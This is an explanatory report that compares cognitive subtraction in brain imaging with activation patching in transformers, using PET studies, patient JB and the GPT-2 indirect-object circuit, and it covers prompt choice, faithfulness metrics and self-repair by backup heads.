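The checks rule out a large lapse of attention, but a smaller difference in difficulty remains possible. The meaning task lowered accuracy by 5 percentage points with clicks and 1 with speech, a difference of about two words in 48, and clicking also produced the largest left frontal increase. Neither check measures how long people worked on each word, which affects a PET reading. If clicking prolonged the meaning judgement more than the letter search, the left frontal increase could grow even if the kind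 of processing stayed the same. The subtraction would still depend on the response, but for a less interesting reason than a change in how the brain handles meaning.

### A model of eight regions

Jennings and colleagues proposed in 1998 that the response method changes how strongly brain regions influence one another. Suppose the meaning task raises activity in one region by 4 units, and a second region receives this activity multiplied by a weight. If the weight is always 0.5, the second region gains 2 units whatever the response method. If the weight is 0.75 with clicking and 0.25 with silent thought, the second region gains 3 units with clicking and 1 with silent thought.

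They relate this to Justine Sergent's argument, made in 1992 and 1994, that additivity requires the brain to process information in series, with no feedback from later regions to earlier ones. Like Van Orden and Paap's similar claim, this is too strong, but Sergent was right to worry about feedback. The brain has many long-range connections that run in both directions, so preparing a response could affect the regions that process meaning before the person has reached an answer.

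Jennings and colleagues estimated the weights using structural equation modelling. They chose eight regions and, for each way of answering, calculated how blood flow in those regions during the meaning task correlated across the 12 participants. They inferred which regions were likely to be connected from studies of monkey anatomy. A computer program then found the connection weights that best reproduced the correlations.

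A model that let each connection's weight differ across the three responses fitted better than one that gave each connection the same weight for all three, with a chi-square difference of 114.04 on 48 degrees of freedom (*p* < 0.001). If the weights were equal, the expected difference would be about 48. Giving a connection three weights instead of one uses two degrees of freedom, so the 48 correspond to 24 connections.

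Some connections, including those between left inferior frontal and left superior temporal cortex, looked similar for all three responses. Letting only these vary between responses improved the fit by 15.11 on 12 degrees of freedom, which was not significant, while letting only the others vary improved it by 98.99 on 36. The researchers concluded that a common network handles meaning and that the response determines which other regions join it. When they fitted the same eight regions to the letter task, the common connections did not consistently reappear, so they considered the network specific to meaning.

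According to the model, a region can also be active for different reasons. Part of the right middle frontal cortex was active with both clicking and silent thought. With clicking, it received a strong positive influence from the left inferior frontal cortex, but with silent thought the strongest influence came from a neighbouring right frontal area. The researchers suggest that earlier studies missed this region's role in meaning because most of them used spoken answers, and its activity was not statistically significant when people spoke.

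Twelve people are very few for such a model. The 24 weights for each response depend on the 28 correlations between eight regions. With 12 people, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.8. The chi-square test is an approximation that works best in large samples. This version was also designed to compare separate groups, but the same 12 people supplied the data for all three responses.

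The evidence for a common network is weaker still. The researchers chose the common connections because they looked alike, then tested for differences in the same data. A non-significant result with so few people does not show that the weights were equal. The estimated influences were strongest with clicking and weakest with silent thought.

As a further check, they predicted each region's activity from the regions connected to it. For left inferior frontal cortex, which had two inputs in the model, the correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.73 with clicking, 0.56 with speech and 0.44 with silent thought. But fitting two unrelated predictors to data from 12 people would explain 2/11 of the variance on average, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43, so the silent-thought result is about what we would expect by chance.

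The model is best treated as a possible explanation of the interaction, which does not depend on the model. There is also evidence from patients that the way of answering matters. People with optic aphasia cannot name an object they see, although they can show by gesture that they know what it is, and can name it if they touch it. Their trouble is with a particular combination of input and response, which we would not expect if the effects of the two simply added up.

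### What several subtractions have in common

If a subtraction gives a different map for each response, researchers can still look for what the maps share. *Cognitive Conjunction* (Price and Friston, 1997) introduced conjunction analysis for this purpose. The process of interest must be the only difference that all the pairs of tasks share. Each pair may differ in other ways, so researchers have more freedom in choosing baselines.

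In their example, people named words, objects, letters or colours. Four regions were active in all four tasks: the midline cerebellum, the left thalamus, the left frontal operculum and the naming area on the underside of the left temporal lobe. Recognising an object differs from recognising a letter, so any visual processing that remains after the two subtractions may be in different places. Activity common to all four tasks is therefore more likely to reflect finding the name.

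Price and Friston present conjunction analysis as having the advantage that it does not depend on pure insertion. In their 2011 review, Friston and Price explain that the method looks for activation in the same place in the absence of an interaction. Researchers therefore test whether the effect changes from one pair to another instead of assuming that it doesn't. The left inferior frontal region in the word-judgement experiment might not qualify, because its increase ranged from large to very small. A strict conjunction can miss a region that contributes to a process in every context but more in some than in others. Price and colleagues recommend using a factorial design and examining both the conjunction, for what the tasks share, and the interaction, for what is specific to each.

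Conjunction analysis cannot remove an unwanted difference that all the pairs share. *Effect of language task demands on the neural response during lexical access*, a 2013 fMRI study, compared words with symbols while people either categorised the words by meaning or silently thought about what they meant. Both tasks activated the left fusiform gyrus and left inferior and middle frontal areas. But both also required people to recognise written words, so the overlap cannot be attributed to meaning alone. *Dissociating neural representations of multiple learned sensorimotor mappings* avoids this problem more deliberately, by combining scanning runs that share only one of three components: planning a movement, executing it or processing the visual target.

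For years, many researchers also used a statistical test, introduced by Friston's group in 1999, that could not support their conclusions. It compared the smallest effect among the subtractions with what would be expected if none of the effects were real. With three independent subtractions and no real effects, the chance that all three reach *p* < 0.37 is 0.37³, or about 0.05. A region could therefore pass at the 5 per cent level even if none of the three subtractions was close to significance. If two effects were real and very strong and the third was absent, the region would pass about 37 per cent of the time.

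Nichols, Brett and colleagues (2005), in *Valid Conjunction Inference with the Minimum Statistic*, pointed out that a significant result on this test shows only that at least one effect is present. They surveyed published studies and found that researchers very often took it to mean that all the effects were present. They proposed requiring every subtraction to be significant on its own, which also works when the subtractions share a baseline and so are not independent. Friston, Penny and Glaser (2005) replied in *Conjunction revisited*, where they reframed the question as whether at least a chosen number of effects are present. They accepted that the usual version of the test supports the conclusion that one or more are present.

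The left inferior frontal region meets the requirement of Nichols's group, since its activation was significant with all three responses. This is good evidence that the region is involved in the meaning task whichever way people answer. The result does not show that the region processes meaning, because the living-or-not judgement may be harder than the letter search with all three responses.

### Patient JB

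Subtraction may work better for simpler systems. In *Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory?*, Paulesu, Shallice and colleagues (2017) studied JB, a woman who had a brain tumour removed at 24. Afterwards she had severe language problems. She recovered very well, except that she could repeat only about three spoken digits, and this did not improve in the following decades.

According to an influential theory, people remember a telephone number for a few seconds with a phonological loop, which consists of a store that briefly holds the sounds and a rehearsal process that silently repeats them. Earlier imaging studies linked the store to the left temporo-parietal junction and rehearsal mainly to Broca's area, in the left inferior frontal cortex. JB had damage to the left temporo-parietal junction, but Broca's area was intact.

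Paulesu and colleagues wanted to know whether rehearsal still worked as usual without the store. Pure insertion assumes that adding a component leaves the others unchanged, and they were testing whether the same is true of removing one. JB saw letters on a screen and raised a finger when a letter's name rhymed with "B". In the control task she saw characters adapted from the Korean alphabet and looked for ones that resembled a target in shape. She had six PET scans for each task.

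She was 77 per cent correct on the rhymes, rising to 90 per cent in the last two blocks. Healthy participants in an earlier study were 98 per cent correct. Subtracting the shape task from the rhyming task showed the strongest activation in Broca's area, which was also active in healthy people in the same comparison, and no activation in the damaged region. The researchers concluded that subtraction logic works, at least for phonological short-term memory.

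However, JB also activated the corresponding regions on the right side of her brain, so these regions may have taken over some of the work. The researchers then used fMRI to scan 14 healthy people, with an average age of 60, during the same tasks. The group showed no significant activation in either right-sided region, but individual analyses showed activation in at least one of the regions in eight people. JB's right-sided activation was therefore not necessarily a result of her injury, though she may still have relied on these regions more than other people do.

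Friston and Price give an example of why spared performance can be misleading. In their patients, damage to the left parietal cortex or to the left putamen and insula did not impair reading if the other area was intact, but damage to both did. They infer that people can read using either of two pathways. In a hypothetical group of patients, two areas might each be damaged in 20 per cent of cases, independently of each other. Then 36 per cent of the patients would have a deficit if reading needed both areas, but only 4 per cent if either was enough. Telling these possibilities apart requires comparing patients with different injuries.

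JB's scans are better evidence than her behaviour alone, because they show that Broca's area was still active when she judged rhymes. But a region can be active and still be working harder than usual, or differently. Her injury was also much larger than the area linked to the store, and the healthy older participants activated the left temporo-parietal junction during the rhyming task too. JB may therefore have lacked something that other people use for rhyming, which would fit her lower accuracy.

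Still, there are reasons to expect the two parts of the phonological loop to be more separable than meaning and response. Psychologists can affect them separately in healthy people. When people have to keep saying something irrelevant, which prevents rehearsal, they no longer find lists of long words harder to remember than lists of short ones. But they still confuse words that sound alike, if they hear the words rather than read them. The rhyming task also places little demand on the store, so losing the store should matter less than it would in a memory task.

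The direction of processing may matter even more. Written letters have no sound, so people must convert them into speech before the store can hold them. In JB's task, the spared system therefore came before the damaged store and could do much of its work without input from the store. Spoken words can enter the store directly. Starr and Barrett gave JB a version of Sternberg's memory-search task with three digits. When she saw the digits, she made no errors and the timing of her brain's electrical response was normal. When she heard them, she was 81 per cent correct and the response came 130 ms late. A rhyming task with spoken letters would therefore be a harder test of whether the rest of her phonological loop worked normally without the store.

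## Name-swap prompts in GPT-2

In a transformer, researchers can put a removed part back for a single trial, or set it to the state it has during a different task. Paulesu's group could study JB's brain without one of its parts, but could do neither.

The best-known experiment of this kind used GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It is tiny by current standards, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how the model predicts "Mary" after text like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The paper calls this task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". John is the subject and the only name that appears twice. The researchers built their sentences from 15 templates, filled with random names, places and objects.

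The main measure was the logit difference, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, so "Mary" was typically about 35 times as probable as "John" (e^3.56 ≈ 35). "Mary" had the higher score in 99.3 per cent of the sentences.

### Patching one head at a time

To find out which heads produce this difference, researchers need a second prompt. One option is to end the sentence with "Mary gave a drink to", so that the right answer becomes John. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe activation patching as three runs of the model:

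1. Run the original prompt and store the output of every head.
2. Run the altered prompt and record the logit difference, still as Mary minus John.
3. Run the altered prompt again, but replace one head's output with the one stored in the first run. The later parts of the model then compute their outputs as usual.

The head's score is the share of the original preference that the patch restores:

(patched − altered) / (original − altered).

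Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 on the original prompt, −3.5 on the altered one and 0 in the patched run. The score is then (0 + 3.5)/(3.5 + 3.5) = 0.5. A score of 1 would mean that patching this head alone fully restores the preference for Mary, and a negative score would mean that it strengthens the preference for John. Researchers repeat the patched run for each of the 144 heads.

Wang's group mostly used a more selective version called path patching. They replaced a head's output only where it feeds directly into a chosen destination, such as the final logits or a particular later head, and held the other heads fixed. They began with the heads that affect the logits directly, then looked for the heads that affect those, and so on back towards the input. Their altered prompts had three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". They found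 26 heads of seven kinds:

| Kind of head | Number | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 4 | Signal the repetition by another route, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Pass the signal on and steer the name movers away from John |
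| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name when the name movers are disabled |

The S stands for "subject". These heads transmit two kinds of information: which name is repeated and where it first appeared. The 26 heads and their connections form a circuit, the part of a model responsible for a task. Wang and colleagues also checked some of the heads' functions separately. On average, the name movers placed 0.59 of their attention on Mary. When the researchers simulated what these heads would output if they attended only to a given name, that name was among the top five predictions more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

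The circuit includes only attention heads. Wang's group left the MLP layers in place, although the model could not do the task when they disabled all the MLP layers after the first.

### The parallel with a brain scan

| Brain imaging | GPT-2 |
|---|---|
| Task and control task | Original and altered prompt |
| Brain region | Attention head |
| Activity in the region | The head's output |
| The person's response | The logit difference |
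| No equivalent in a scan | Replacing a head's output with its output on the other prompt |

If researchers only recorded a head's output on both prompts and subtracted one from the other, they would have the equivalent of two brain scans, but patching also intervenes in the model. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) makes the same distinction within AI research between patching, which tests for a cause, and probing, which measures how activations correlate with some property of the text.

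Stewart's group also intervened, using magnetic pulses on people, but the pulses put the cortex into a state that no task produces. Patching gives the head the state it has when the model processes the other prompt, which meets the demand of Craver, Glennan and Povich that induced activity match the activity the task produces. However, the rest of the model is processing a different prompt, and the combination may never occur naturally.

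Wang's group, and Zhang and Nanda, present patching as causal analysis and do not discuss cognitive subtraction, so this report infers the connection to pure insertion from their experiments. Pure insertion requires that changing a name in the prompt changes only the process being studied, and that patching one head has the same effect whatever the other heads are doing.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe two imaginary circuits in which the effect of one head depends on another. In the table, 1 means that the model gives the original answer and 0 that it does not:

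| State of heads A and B | Model needs both heads | Either head is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Both altered | 0 | 0 |
| Only A original | 0 | 1 |
| Only B original | 0 | 1 |
| Both original | 1 | 1 |

When the model needs both heads, restoring A alone in the altered prompt doesn't recover the answer, but altering A alone in the original prompt loses it. When either head is enough, restoring A alone recovers the answer, and altering A alone does no harm. A researcher who patches single heads in only one direction can therefore miss heads that matter. In factorial terms, the interaction between A and B is 1 when both heads are needed and −1 when either is enough. The backup name movers make GPT-2 behave somewhat like the circuit where either head is enough.

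### Head 8.6 and the choice of altered prompt

An altered prompt usually changes more than one feature. Heimersheim and Nanda list several versions of the name sentence, and the other studies add a few more:

| Names in the prompt | Which names appear | Place of the repeated name | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| John, Mary … John (original) | John and Mary | first | Mary |
| John, Mary … Mary | the same | second | John |
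| Mary, John … John | the same | second | Mary |
| Alice, Bob … Alice | new names | first | Bob |
| John, Mary … Carol | one new name | none repeats | unclear |
| Alice, Bob … John | two new names | none repeats | unclear |
| Alice, Bob … Carol | new names | none repeats | unclear |

Ending the sentence with "Mary gave" changes which name repeats and where it first appeared, but a name still repeats. A head that only detects that some name has occurred twice would give the same output on this prompt as on the original. Ending the sentence with "Carol gave" removes the repetition, so this contrast can reveal such a head. But it also introduces a new name and leaves the sentence without a clear answer, and a head might respond to either change.

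The choice of which names to replace can decide whether a head seems to matter. Head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6, counting from zero) is one of the four S-inhibition heads. Zhang and Nanda patched every head and averaged the results over 500 sentences. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean effect. When they replaced the second "John" with "Mary", they detected 8.6 on all three of their metrics, which suggests that it helps the model choose a name. When they kept the second "John" and replaced the first two names with unrelated ones, they did not detect it on any of them. A researcher who ran only this second experiment would probably leave 8.6 out of the circuit.

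This is probably because 8.6 mainly transmits the position of the repeated name. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms in language models, found that 8.6 fits this role better than the role of transmitting the name itself. Its output on the original prompt steers the name movers away from the first name and towards the second. In the first experiment the second name is Mary, so the patch raises the score for Mary. In "Alice and Bob … John", the same output steers them away from Alice and towards Bob, which hardly affects the difference between the scores for Mary and John.

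Two of the name movers, 9.6 and 10.0, showed the opposite pattern. Zhang and Nanda missed both heads when they swapped the second name, but detected them on most metrics when they replaced the first two names. This makes sense because name movers carry the name itself, so patching one can bring "Mary" into a sentence about Alice and Bob. But a head that falls short of the threshold may still have an effect, because the threshold depends on how much the other heads' effects vary. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying several changes to the prompt.

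### Swapping a name or adding noise

Some researchers add random noise to the list of numbers that represents a word, instead of swapping in another name, so that the numbers no longer identify the word. Zhang and Nanda did this to the second "John", using noise three times as variable as the model's normal word representations.

When Zhang and Nanda added noise, head 0.10 appeared to make the model worse at the task. Wang's group had found that this head helps, by attending from the second "John" to the first and signalling the repetition. Zhang and Nanda found that the noise largely removes this attention pattern. They had meant to remove information about one name, but they also disrupted the head they wanted to study.

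A further experiment works as a test of pure insertion. On the original sentences, the name movers place an average of 0.58 of their attention on Mary. When "Mary" replaces the second "John", the name movers attend to John in the same way. With noise, they divide their attention, with 0.26 on Mary and 0.21 on John. If the alteration changes only what the S-inhibition heads pass on, restoring those heads should restore the answer. It did after a name swap, with a score of 1.04, but the score after noise was only 0.49, so the noise must have changed other processing that the name movers depend on.

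The name swap therefore comes much closer to pure insertion than the noise does, at least for the processing that affects the choice between Mary and John. The score of 1.04 is an average, and changes that don't affect this choice would not show up in it.

The two methods also give different results on other tasks. Kevin Meng and colleagues had earlier used noise to study how models recall facts, such as the city where a landmark stands, and found that the MLP layers in the early middle of the model mattered most. Zhang and Nanda repeated the analysis in GPT-2 XL, a larger model, with 145 pairs of matched facts. The peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped facts. On arithmetic problems in another model, GPT-J, the concentration was up to four times as sharp with swapped numbers as with noise. Researchers therefore cannot correct for noise by assuming that it always exaggerates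 the peak.

### Identity crossed with position

Wang and colleagues used a factorial design to separate the two signals from the S-inhibition heads. They replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from six kinds of sentence. The signal about the name could be the original one, a random one or the opposite one, so that it pointed to Mary instead of John. The signal about its position could be the original or the opposite. These are the resulting logit differences:

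| | Original position | Opposite position | Effect of position |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original name** | 3.55 | −0.99 | 4.54 |
| **Random name** | 2.45 | −1.96 | 4.41 |
| **Opposite name** | 1.77 | −3.16 | 4.93 |

The effect of position is nearly the same in every row. Between the first row and the last, the interaction is 4.54 − 4.93 = −0.39, which is small compared with the effects themselves. Wang's group summarise the results with an additive formula,

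logit difference ≈ 2.31P + 0.99T,

where P is 1 for the original position and −1 for the opposite one, and T is 1, 0 or −1 for the original, random or opposite name. The average error is about 7 per cent of the original logit difference. All six results lie above the formula's predictions, so adding a constant of about 0.3 would remove more than half of the error. The constant could reflect a small preference for Mary that doesn't depend on the S-inhibition heads.

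A single subtraction in any row would have given roughly the right estimate of the effect of position, unlike in the object-naming experiment. Logits are a sensible scale for this test because the components add their outputs together. But the result covers only one pair of signals from four heads, so it doesn't justify expecting additivity elsewhere in the model.

### What both prompts share

If a head gives the same output on both prompts, patching it changes nothing, so its score is exactly zero even if the model could not do the task without it. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them can find components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not components that register that the answer must be a country.

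In the name task, every version of the sentence calls for a name, so none of the contrasts can show how the model comes to predict a name. The logit difference also misses any head that raises the scores of all names equally, because Mary's score minus John's stays the same even if the head's output differs between the prompts.

Setting a component's output to zero can reveal shared processing, but later components may rely on that output's usual average, and Wang's group found the results noisy. When they tested the whole circuit, they instead replaced the output of each head outside it with that head's average over sentences that had three different names. This removes whatever varies among those sentences and keeps whatever is constant, such as the grammar.

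Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, illustrate the difference with a tiny transformer that other researchers built to run a known program, which reports the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection carries only the characters' positions, which are the same for every input. Replacing its signal with the signal from another input therefore changes nothing, but setting it to zero destroys information the program needs.

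Whether the connection belongs to the mechanism therefore depends on whether keeping track of position counts as part of the task, just as the cyclist had to decide whether locking her bicycle was part of buying bread. In an earlier study, three automated methods for finding circuits seemed to make mistakes on this model and a similar one. The methods replaced signals with those from other inputs, but the researchers scored them against a list of connections that matter when signals are set to zero. When Miller and colleagues instead used a list of the connections that matter under replacement, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

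### Logits and probabilities

Zhang and Nanda compared the logit difference with the probability of the right name. Measuring probability can miss heads that work against the right answer, because probability cannot fall below zero. After they replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the average probability of the original answer was only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. A harmful head had to lower it by at least 0.027 to be detected, and head 11.10, one of the two negative name movers, lowered it by only 0.022. When they used three unrelated names, the probability was only 0.0005 before patching, and they detected neither negative name mover. They detected both heads in each experiment when they used the logit difference.

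The logit difference is usually the better choice for finding components, but it can overstate the model's success. The model only has to score "Mary" above "John", which it did in 99.3 per cent of the sentences that Wang's group tested. Mueller and colleagues had GPT-2 small choose the next word from its whole vocabulary, and reported an accuracy of 92 per cent on their own sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts the model's accuracy at 79.7 per cent. The sentences differed, so the measure is not the only cause of the gaps. Still, a circuit that explains the choice between two names does not fully explain why the model produces "Mary".

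### How much of the behaviour the circuit explains

When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of everything outside their circuit with averages, the logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10. The circuit therefore reproduced 87 per cent of the full model's preference for Mary. Researchers call this percentage the circuit's faithfulness.

Miller and colleagues repeated this test with several reasonable variations. Scores rose sharply when they replaced signals on individual connections instead of whole heads. Scores fell when they used outputs from a single altered sentence instead of an average, and also when they replaced outputs at every word instead of only at the words the circuit doesn't use. Some combinations gave scores above 100 per cent and others below zero. The version closest to the circuit Wang's group had described had a median well over 100 per cent, meaning that the isolated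 circuit gave Mary a larger advantage than the whole model did.

The score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both pairs average 2.5, so dividing one average by the other gives 100 per cent. But the circuit scores 75 per cent on the first sentence and 200 per cent on the second, which average 137.5 per cent. In the real data, averaging the percentages also gave much higher results, and a few sentences had scores in the tens of thousands of per cent. This can happen when the full model gives the two names nearly equal logits, because the calculation then divides by a number close to zero.

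The 87 per cent figure is thus correct for one particular test, but it does not mean that the circuit performs 87 per cent of the computation. Miller and colleagues looked at seven earlier studies of this kind and found that no two used the same procedure. They argue that the procedure partly determines which task the circuit has to perform.

### When both names repeat

Wang's group suggested that the circuit follows a rule: find the names, remove any that repeat and output the one that remains. Only the subject repeats in all their original sentences, so they cannot show what the model does when both names repeat. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested this case by inserting the sentence "Mary was happy" just before "John gave a drink to". The rule would then remove both names and leave no answer.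 In a third version, Mary appears three times.

| | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary appears once | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Mary appears twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Mary appears three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The full model does worse on the new sentences but still usually gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John". Wang's group had already tested a similar sentence, with a control for length. An extra "Mary" made "John" the more probable answer in 23.4 per cent of cases, compared with 0.4 per cent for an extra "John" in the same place, so the added length cannot explain the errors.

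The circuit's success is an artefact of the test. Researchers isolate the circuit by cutting the connections outside it. The circuit includes connections from the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition, but none from the second "Mary", because the original sentences had no second "Mary". The isolated circuit can therefore detect that "John" is repeated, but not "Mary". In the full model, head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the isolated circuit it attends mainly to "John".

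Nainani and colleagues then searched for a new circuit for each kind of sentence. Both times they found the same 26 heads and the original 110 connections, plus 10 more connections when Mary appears twice and 20 more when she appears three times. The new circuits reproduced 77 and 78 per cent of the full model's logit difference. So the original contrast had identified heads that the model also uses in harder sentences, but the rule that Wang's group inferred from it was too simple.

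### Fixed prompt pairs since 2025

Researchers now often treat the altered prompt as part of the task's definition. The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues supplies a fixed set of counterfactual prompts for each original, so everyone who uses it measures the same contrasts. Mueller and colleagues point out that when the altered prompt replaces one of the original names with a random one, the task becomes choosing the indirect object over a random name, which differs from producing the indirect object. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used the same fixed pairs.

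Fixed prompt pairs make methods comparable, but they don't establish which contrast is right. On the name task in GPT-2, one search method found circuits whose average gap from the full model was 0.03 with counterfactual prompts and 0.29 with average outputs. Random circuits had a gap of 0.75. Mueller and colleagues expected counterfactual prompts to do better because the benchmark also uses them to evaluate the circuits.

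The contrast in their multiple-choice task can distinguish a component that represents the position of the right answer from one that represents its letter. Suppose the original prompt has options A to D and the right answer is D. The counterfactual prompt labels the options Q to T and puts the right answer first, at Q. If a component represents position, patching it into the original prompt should make the model answer A, the letter of the first option there, whereas if it represents the letter, the model should answer Q. In Meta's Llama-3.1 8B, the best method found activations that behaved as predicted in up to 91 per cent of cases for position and 100 per cent for the letter.

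Mueller and colleagues applied the same idea to the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2. When they assigned each whole head to one signal, the best assignment was position for heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6, and the name for head 8.10. They predicted the logit difference more accurately when they assigned parts of each head's output instead, which suggests that a single head can carry both signals. A whole head may therefore be too large a unit for separating the signals, just as a brain region can be.

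Several studies from 2026 use more than one kind of altered prompt. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* swaps either the letter of the correct option or its content. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, which examines how models count letters in words, changes the word, the letter being counted, or both. Changing only the letter leaves the word the same, so comparing those prompts cannot reveal a component that encodes the word's spelling the same way whichever letter is counted.

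The choice of altered input doesn't always matter much. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compares four kinds in models trained on protein sequences, where the task is to recognise repeated segments. The kind of input affected the size of the circuit more than the mechanism found, and the circuits found with one kind lay largely inside those found with the others.

Patching single places in a model can also leave most of a contrast unexplained. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) patched activations between pairs of prompts in two models that write out their reasoning. Patching two sets of words that had seemed important recovered 16.2 per cent of the difference in one model's output and 19.3 per cent in the other's. This was about 2 to 8 times as much as patching random words recovered, depending on the comparison. The rest could come from words the researchers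 did not patch, or from effects that appear only when several parts of the model change together.

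## Backup heads and compensation inside a transformer

Subtraction looks safer in a transformer than in a brain, because a transformer really does add up the outputs of its parts. The running total at each position, called the residual stream, starts as the list of numbers that represents the token. In simplified notation, it ends as

r = e + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ,

where e is the starting list and each c is one component's output. To score a candidate next token, the model multiplies r by a fixed list of weights w for that token and divides by a normalisation factor S, which grows with the size of the numbers in r:

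logit = (w·e + w·c₁ + w·c₂ + … + w·cₙ) / S.

As long as S stays the same, each component adds w·c/S to the logit, whatever the other components add. Researchers call this amount the component's direct effect.

The sum is exact for outputs that the components have already produced, but each output depends on the earlier ones:

cₖ = fₖ(e + c₁ + … + cₖ₋₁).

An earlier head can change where a later head attends, as the S-inhibition heads do to the name mover heads in GPT-2. The model also normalises the residual stream before each layer, so one large output shrinks the layer's other inputs. The MLP layers respond nonlinearly to what they receive. Removing one component can therefore change what later components add to the stream.

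Suppose head A adds 3 to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". A later head B adds 2 minus half of whatever A adds, and the rest of the model adds 1. With S fixed, the logit differences are:

| | B working | B removed | What B adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A working** | 3 + 0.5 + 1 = 4.5 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 0.5 |
| **A removed** | 2 + 1 = 3 | 1 | 2 |
| **What A adds** | 1.5 | 3 | |

Head A's direct effect is 3, but removing A lowers the total by only 1.5, because head B's contribution rises from 0.5 to 2. The interaction between the two heads is 1.5 − 3 = −1.5. Pure insertion fails here, even though every step is a simple sum, because A's presence changes how much B contributes.

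### From backup heads to the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues found such heads in GPT-2 small when they disabled all three name movers, the heads that copy "Mary" to the output, but the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. They then looked for heads that now affected the logits directly, and called the eight strongest backup name movers. Before the name movers were disabled, four of these eight had behaved much like them, two had attended equally to both names and copied both, and two had copied "John".

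*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) gives figures for one of the eight backup heads, head 10.6. In the intact model, it already places 0.29 of its attention on "Mary" but adds only 0.07 to the logit difference. When the name movers are removed, it adds 0.21.

Wang's group suspected that dropout caused the compensation. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it doesn't come to depend on any one of them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed that compensation also occurs in a model trained without dropout, a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They replaced the output of one whole attention layer with its output on other prompts, and measured the direct effect of every later layer before and after the replacement.

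In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer after the replacement. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP layers, which often lower the score of the most likely token in the intact model, lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted the token was removed. When the removed layer was in the middle of the model, the two responses together made up for about 70 per cent of the loss.

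Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers and factual prompts to single heads and ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 is removed and the logit falls by 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in several families of models, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama. It was partial on average and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. They concluded that a single explanation was unlikely.

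### What does the compensating

Part of the repair comes from the normalisation factor. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. If S is the factor before the removal and S′ the factor after it, Rushing and Nanda's formula for a head with no later components to affect is

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

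Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2 per cent change in the factor offsets more than half of the head's effect, although no other component has behaved differently.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling adds back about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. Elsewhere in the paper they describe this figure as a share of the self-repair, and they warn against treating it as precise. The rescaling should matter less for a logit difference. It adds back only 0.07 if the logit of 15 is replaced by a difference of 3.5.

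A second source is erasure, in which a later component routinely cancels part of an earlier one's output. If an early component adds 1 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the first lowers the logit by only 0.3. In 2023 McDougall and colleagues found a head in GPT-2 small that works this way, lowering the score of whatever token the model is currently predicting. Rushing and Nanda later found that individual neurons in the last MLP layer also erase earlier output. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each layer, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10 per cent of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of the cases they examined. But which neurons compensate depends on the text. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16 per cent of tokens.

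McGrath and colleagues use two toy models to show that erasure and a true backup can look the same when a component is removed. In one, a later component always cancels an earlier one, so their joint contribution is zero with or without the earlier component. In the other, the later component does nothing until the earlier one fails, and then supplies the missing value. Removing the earlier component leaves the output unchanged in both models, but that component was doing useful work only in the second.

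Rushing and Nanda considered a third explanation for the backup heads, in which several heads may be able to do the same job and the first to do it may write a signal that the job is done. When they gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began to copy names as well. This fits the explanation, but not every kind of head seems to have a substitute. Rushing and Nanda observed informally that previous token and induction heads did not seem to be repaired.

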